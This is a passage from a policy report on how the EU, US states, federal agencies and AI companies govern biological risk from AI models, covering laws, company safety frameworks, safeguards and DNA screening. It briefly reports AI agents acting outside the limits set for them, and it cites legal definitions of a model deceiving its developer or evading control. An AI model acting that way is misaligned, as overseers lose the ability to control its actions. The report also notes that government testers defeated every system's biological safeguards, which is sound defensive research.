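The Commission's public warnings became stronger after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The incidents involved computer security, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a dispute over biology.

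In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. It appears not to have fined any provider or recalled any model under these powers by early December, although it may have taken other steps without announcing them. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter for biological risk because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company ignored a worrying test result.

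### Should providers set their own limits?

Critics of the Code can object that the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk is acceptable. Two providers with the same test results could disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. A provider under commercial pressure could also set its risk tiers so that its next model is likely to pass. Requiring external evaluation improves the tests, but the evaluators don't decide whether to release the model.

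Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows enough about uplift to write a good numerical limit into law. The Code instead requires providers to justify their tiers and show their evidence to a regulator that can test the model. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can also challenge a provider that followed every step but set a very lax limit.

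This reply is convincing only if the AI Office has the expertise to challenge a company's biological risk assessment. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for many more technical staff, including an AI safety unit of 100 people. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists even though it had no regulation to enforce. The Commission is not publicly known to have rejected any provider's judgement that a biological risk was acceptable. For now, providers mostly choose their own limits in practice, although they must defend them to a regulator that can impose large fines.

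### Do the duties burden innovation?

Companies have complained that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome, and some pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act. The Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

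Some of the industry's objections have little to do with severe risks. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI called parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and criticised the copyright rules. But xAI also said that another part promotes AI safety, and it signed only the safety chapter. Its complaint is therefore weak evidence against the duties on biological risk.

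To meet these duties, a provider must pay for specialised tests and strong cybersecurity, and it may have to delay a release while external evaluators work. Large companies can bear these burdens more easily. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher computation threshold to reduce the burden on local firms.

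The Code reduces some of this burden. Smaller companies can submit less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. Models that are at least as safe as a suitable earlier model need less testing. The experts who led the drafting shared some of the concern about the threshold, since they wanted the duties to apply only to the most advanced models. The burden is a better reason to update the threshold than to drop the duties.

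The duties may also hinder legitimate biological research. The Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening beneficial biomedical abilities, and providers must describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report. But the Code sets no limit on how often a model may refuse legitimate requests, so a provider that faces fines for doing too little about biological risk may block useful questions along with dangerous ones.

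## Disclosure and audit laws in US states

Congress had passed no general AI law by early December 2026, so the United States had no federal equivalent of the EU's duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which require the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and to follow them. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes a December panel where a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would soon pass a comprehensive law.

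### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward this total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

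SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. This definition excludes most biological AI models, however much computation they use. Unlike the European Commission, a state regulator cannot extend the rules to a dangerous model below the computation threshold. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

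A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the first of these conditions concerns biology. An attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters would fall short of the casualty threshold.

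The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion works much like uplift, but is harder to apply to troubleshooting. A model may combine public facts into advice about one person's failed experiment, and a developer and the state could reasonably disagree about whether that advice was already public.

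A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it:

- sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- manages risks from its own internal use of its models

The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months.

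A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is of limited use for biological risk because three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If users found a reliable way past a model's biological safeguards and nobody was hurt, the developer would not normally have to tell the state.

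Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include people who run biological tests. They can report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no incident has occurred. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

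Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows up to 3%. The publicity from a lawsuit could well cost such a company more than the penalty.

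### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought it closer to California's SB 53, partly by using revenue to decide which developers count as large. Both laws now use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

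The RAISE Act's main addition for biological risk is faster incident reporting. Under the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. If someone used a model to help release a contagious agent, faster reporting could help public-health officials trace and contain it, but the developer would first have to connect the outbreak to its model.

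In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Developers must register with the state from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year.

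The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

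Illinois also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditing AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing companies, to help identify standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence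 Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

Developers have some legal reason to take part in audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The developer could use a good audit to show that it had taken care, though a victim could use a bad one to show that the developer had ignored a warning.

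The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove those that break the rules. The registry will open a year after the first Illinois audits fall due, so it will not help with the early ones.

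| Law | When it applies | What it could add for biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Now | A published account of how large developers handle help with biological weapons |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Earlier notice to officials after an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | An outsider who checks unredacted documents every year |
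| California SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | Recognised experts and methods for assessing dangerous capabilities, if developers choose to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Registry by January 2029 | Checks on the independence of auditors |

### A weak plan that a company follows

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and safeguards, but it does not set a level for either. A developer could publish a framework with a biological capability threshold that none of its models will reach soon, and promise only that models below it will refuse direct requests for help with weapons. If the developer followed this framework and described it honestly, it would probably comply with the law. The Attorney General could sue the developer for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but not simply for making weak promises.

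The main reply is that publication lets others hold the company to its commitments. Courts can do so most directly, because SB 53 makes a published framework enforceable. A company that quietly dropped a promised biological test would risk a penalty, while dropping a purely voluntary promise would not break SB 53 or any similar law. The state laws also leave other legal duties in place. After an attack, victims might cite a company's framework as evidence of negligence if it was much weaker than its competitors' frameworks, though they would still have to show that the model contributed to their injuries.

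Customers and rivals have less reason to act. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which companies disclose information and investors judge it. Investors who misjudge a company lose their own money, but most victims of a biological attack would not be the AI developer's customers. A customer may prefer a model that refuses fewer biology questions. Rivals can criticise a weak framework, but they can also copy it to save money.

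The published documents are also less informative about biological risk. Developers may redact details to protect public safety, and they have good reason to here, since a precise account of what a filter catches could help someone evade it. Readers may therefore learn that a safeguard exists but not whether it works.

Audits help with this problem because auditors can see information that the public cannot. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a promised test. Because the audit covers the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the auditor could also find that the company had called a safeguard effective when internal results showed otherwise.

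The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, which does not require a strong plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. His point supports SB 813's work on standards as much as it counts against mandatory audits. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the panel, raised the problem that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

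Audits can make a developer's promises more reliable without making them more demanding. To demand more of developers, a state would have to set minimum safeguards itself or, like the EU, require developers to justify the remaining risk to a regulator that can overrule them.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The December 2025 executive order that set up the Justice Department's task force also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

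In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. Under its framework, states could enforce general laws on fraud and child protection against AI companies, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). That principle would rule out most of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. It would be less of a threat to state rules for DNA suppliers, such as California's screening bill AB 1864, because those rules do not regulate AI development.

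According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a bipartisan House draft in June would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but offered more in return. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For biological risk, these federal duties would have been stricter than any state's, but they would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them.

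The FRONTIER Act followed in July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national rules on the same subjects. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed changing it to override only less protective state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

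In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency lacks that power. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the state replaced it before any court ruled. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws on frontier developers. The Democrats, who will control the House from January, look more likely to set a minimum standard than to ban state rules.

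### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot easily follow different AI rules in each state. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes", as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

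Most of this argument concerns other kinds of AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) lists discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and privacy among the subjects of recent state bills. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses, but the main duties in the three frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

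The three laws are also fairly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models nationwide. The laws differ on deadlines and audits, but a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule everywhere. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law also let developers comply through equivalent federal rules if the state recognises them. The California provision covers only incident reporting, while the Illinois one also requires equivalent audits.

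Other states could still weaken this consistency by adopting different definitions or thresholds. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill and is considering mandatory audits. He defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" and says a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, such as a contagious pathogen, to the federal government. The better objection to pre-emption is that Congress might remove the state duties without replacing them, which Trahan's proposal would avoid.

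## Light-touch national policy: voluntary commitments and government testing

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no US law would specifically require AI developers to assess or reduce the biological risk from their models. Model-level protection would come from the companies' own safety policies and from government institutes that test models with the companies' consent. US federal policy and the United Kingdom already rely on this combination.

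### Federal testing in the United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) contains three biosecurity measures. Under the first two, federally funded institutions should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and suppliers should share information about suspicious customers. The third directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, to work with security agencies and research institutions to build tests for national security risks from AI models. The plan imposes no duty on model developers.

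CAISI leads these evaluations in partnership with developers and draws on other agencies for expertise in biological risk, according to a guide to the plan by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Biology is one of several subjects, and the law firm Steptoe also lists deepfakes, critical infrastructure, foreign influence and the use of foreign AI systems. CAISI cannot stop a release. If its testers found that a model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer would decide what to do.

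In June 2026 the White House sought earlier access to new models through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order provides for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is roughly the appropriate time for most evaluations under the EU's Code, but it leaves little time to fix any problems testers find. The order also focuses on cybersecurity, so it may do less about biological risk than its general title suggests.

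Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more cautious turn by an administration that had given AI companies a relatively free hand.

The administration kept the details of the testing arrangement confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the order. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how much biological testing the government expects or what happens after a worrying result.

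Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle check whether a company's biological safeguards work as claimed. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could go back on its public promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

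### Testing and existing regulators in the United Kingdom

The UK government founded its testing institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff measure how well models help with biological and chemical problems and how long the models' safeguards withstand attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse, but they defeated the safeguards of every system they tested.

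The comparison is good evidence that developers can improve their safeguards without a legal requirement, but weaker evidence that voluntary testing caused the improvement, since the companies had their own reasons to make it. The institute can tell a developer about a weakness and test the fix, but like CAISI it cannot order the developer to delay a release.

For everything else, the UK relies mainly on existing regulators, which apply general principles such as safety and transparency in their own fields. This approach suits AI products that already have a regulator, such as diagnostic software, but it fits less well for a chatbot that helps a novice plan work with a pathogen. The Health and Safety Executive regulates the laboratory and the police can investigate a plot, but until one of them has something to act on, no regulator is clearly responsible for the model.

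A frontier AI bill could fill that gap. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no such bill. A week after that, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

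Some biosecurity specialists have defended starting with voluntary measures, at least for biological AI models. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written by Smith, Rose and colleagues for the UK think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that nobody yet understands the risks and possible safeguards well enough to write a law with the right scope. It recommends that, in the meantime, the government publish guidelines, ask developers to commit to them and investigate other ways to encourage compliance. The argument supports voluntary rules as a first stage, and weakens the longer that stage lasts. It also applies less well to general-purpose models, which government specialists have tested for years.

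### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Neither government limits the biological risk a model may pose, so developers set their own limits. Anthropic published the first policy that does this in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

The policies tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A developer tests a new model and adds the safeguards if the model has reached the threshold. Developers have often added them earlier, when they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

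OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for any model that reaches its main threshold, "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices this much help and was acting as a precaution.

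Anthropic divides the problem in a similar way. Its 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, name two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines them and describes the planned response.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 |
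| CB-2, novel weapons | Take the place of the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon | Apply protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |

The demanding definition of CB-2 concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and specialists who might number only in the hundreds worldwide. The team in the definition has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic compares what this team could do with Anthropic's model and with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if the baseline moved with the market, each new model would look less dangerous as similar models spread.

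Anthropic also acted as a precaution when it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It is harder to judge whether a model has reached CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests by outside experts, trials with biologists and automated tasks. The model was poor at distinguishing workable plans from unworkable ones, an important reason for concluding that it could not replace a specialist.

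That conclusion depends more on expert opinion than on a score. Two expert panels could disagree about the same answers, and a company under pressure to release a model has some freedom to choose which one to believe.

### What the safeguards do

Once a model reaches a threshold, developers combine several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes these safeguards in a briefing on biological misuse.

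The earliest safeguard limits the model's knowledge and abilities. Developers can leave hazardous documents out of the training data or try to remove a hazardous ability after training. Either method can damage useful knowledge, and removal after training is often easy to reverse.

Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the underlying knowledge, and users sometimes find ways to reach it. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers work independently of the model's refusals, but they slow down answers and can block legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first version it deployed.

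Companies also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across messages, verify users' identities, refuse service in some countries and release a new model to a small group first. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers so that they can do legitimate work. Such exemptions mean the classifiers hinder scientific research less, but they also make it more important to vet users, and the Forum warns that people can deceive identity checks. Nearly all these measures fail once a model's weights are public.

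Monitoring has led to action in at least a few cases. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company described five biological cases and banned the accounts, although it had not proved that the users intended to make weapons. The cases involved scientists, which fits the concern that AI may help people who already have some skill. The voluntary system also left Anthropic to decide what counted as suspicious, whom to ban and when to share information with the authorities.

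A safeguard can also fail without anyone attacking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted reviewers.

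Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said the discovery led it to consider other unknown gaps more likely.

The episode counts both for and against the voluntary approach. Anthropic published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from Anthropic's rivals. But the filters were a central part of the company's promised protection against biological misuse, and they were missing from a large service for 11 months before it noticed. A law might not have prevented the mistake, but regular outside inspection would have offered another chance to catch it.

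### What outsiders can check

Most public knowledge of these safeguards comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an internal document redacted to remove company secrets, preliminary analyses and information that could help an attacker. The last of these should stay private, but readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

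One solution is to let an independent specialist read the full version. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, did this with the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The report covers known and novel weapons, and includes evidence about ways to bypass the safeguards and how the company deals with them. A reviewer with access to such material can tell the public whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion without publishing the dangerous parts.

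Reviewers who depend on a company for access can still criticise it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different section of the same Risk Report, on automated AI research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and other kinds of evidence. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in which METR discussed the redactions in the public version. Neither review concerned biology, but both show that outsiders can find errors that a redacted document might hide.

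Outside reviewers who start from a company's report can test its reasoning but have little chance of finding a system that it leaves out. The February report, for example, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". To find such a system, reviewers would need to inspect the company's operations, as auditors do.

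Anthropic also keeps much of the control over when such reviews happen. Under its policy, it aims to submit Risk Reports to independent reviewers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at the company, can demand an outside review, but The Next Web reports that it had not done so for the August report. Voluntary outside review can improve a good safety programme, but a company with a bad one is unlikely to invite reviewers.

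Government institutes can test a model directly instead of reading about it, and they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons that few private reviewers have. They can also publish some of their results, as the US and UK institutes did in 2024 with a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that covered biological abilities. But an institute that relies on consent must agree with the developer on what it may see, and it may hesitate to publish results if doing so would lose it access to the next model. Because the US framework is confidential, it is harder for the public to judge how well the institutes manage this conflict.

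### When a company changes its promise

The main objection to relying on these policies is that companies can withdraw their own promises. The Belfer Center calls company frameworks useful but "nonstandardized and vulnerable to competitive pressure". Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the clearest example of the problem.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with what it called a "comprehensive rewrite", which separates what the company plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to meet them in some situations where it is confident that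 its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the public would still face the risk from their models. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's framework has a comparable provision that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

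The argument is strongest when competitors already offer novices the same dangerous help. But if only one or two companies have a model that could replace a rare weapons specialist, their safeguards could make a large difference whatever other companies do.

Anthropic's plans fall furthest short of its own recommendations for models at CB-2. At CB-1, it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. At CB-2, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security good enough to resist most operations by leading state hackers. For its own CB-2 models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for CB-1. It may do more, but it has not said it expects to meet the recommended standard, as it has for CB-1.

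Anthropic has also redefined the threshold. According to The Next Web, the novel-weapons threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, the company said that its models may already give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. The same models might therefore have met the old one.

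The new wording is defensible, because "significantly help" is vague and a useful scientific assistant could meet that standard without bringing a new weapon much closer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that substitution for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the company now considers only that scenario. He expects AI companies to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on a response in advance. He wants a much higher bar for relaxing rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, but he doesn't want the rules to be permanent, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid making strict ones.

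Defenders of voluntary policies can point out that companies revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while most legislatures would struggle to amend a law once in that time. It introduced its stronger biological protections in May 2025, before the EU's duties took effect and California passed SB 53. GovAI notes that company frameworks then provided a foundation for those laws and for New York's. A legislature that had set its own detailed threshold in law in 2023 would probably have chosen a worse one.

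GovAI also cautiously defends the February revision. It thinks companies should be honest about their constraints rather than retain commitments they will not follow. It also thinks that whether the change does good on balance will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies respond. Governments can at least learn from an honest, weaker promise what they cannot expect a company to do voluntarily.

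Speed is an advantage for tests and safeguards, which have to keep up with new models and attacks. It is a much weaker reason to let a company decide how much risk the public should accept, because that judgement does not need revising every few weeks. A law can fix the duty to keep severe risks acceptably low and leave the methods to guidance that changes more quickly, as the EU has tried to do. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute has the legal power to make those decisions.

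## Sector rules for synthetic DNA and pathogen research

A DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a research funder can refuse a grant, without knowing whether an AI model helped plan the work. The US government rewrote its rules for both in 2026, issuing a policy on pathogen research in July and one on DNA orders in November. Both policies attach conditions to federal money, so they mainly bind those who take it. The European Commission and lawmakers in Congress and California have proposed duties that would apply directly to DNA suppliers.

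Synthesis companies began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good. Private groups responded, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

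### How a supplier screens an order

A customer sends a synthesis company a sequence as a text file, and the company screens the order before making and shipping the matching DNA or RNA. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company usually compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

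Screening starts with the sequence. Under the US framework of 2024, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match was a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an organism or toxin outside those lists contained the identical sequence, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Without this exception, many harmless orders would raise an alarm, because related organisms share much of their DNA.

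A comparison like this finds sequences that resemble known threats. It can miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar, which is a bigger worry now that biological AI models can propose new sequences. The alternative is to assess what a sequence would do in a living thing. Function is a better guide to danger than resemblance, but it is harder to establish because biologists do not know what every sequence does.

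A supplier can't infer a customer's intentions from a match, because scientists who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need genetic material from dangerous pathogens. The supplier therefore has to find out who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. The customer may be buying for someone else. US guidance recommends checking each recipient of a sequence of concern, including its end users, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness office.

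A hypothetical example shows why suppliers need to check both sequences and customers. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 orders contain a sequence of concern, and that one of the 1,000 comes from someone planning harm. A supplier that refused all 1,000 would stop that person but also block 999 legitimate orders. If it instead used a customer check that catches 90% of malicious buyers and wrongly delays 2% of legitimate ones, it would have a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous order and would delay about 20 legitimate orders. The sequence check reduces the number of customers who need close attention, and the customer check then identifies which of them are likely to be malicious.

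Staff can then ship an order that has a good explanation, hold it while they ask for more information, or refuse it. These decisions depend partly on judgement, and companies have a financial reason to accept a weak explanation because refusing an order means losing the sale.

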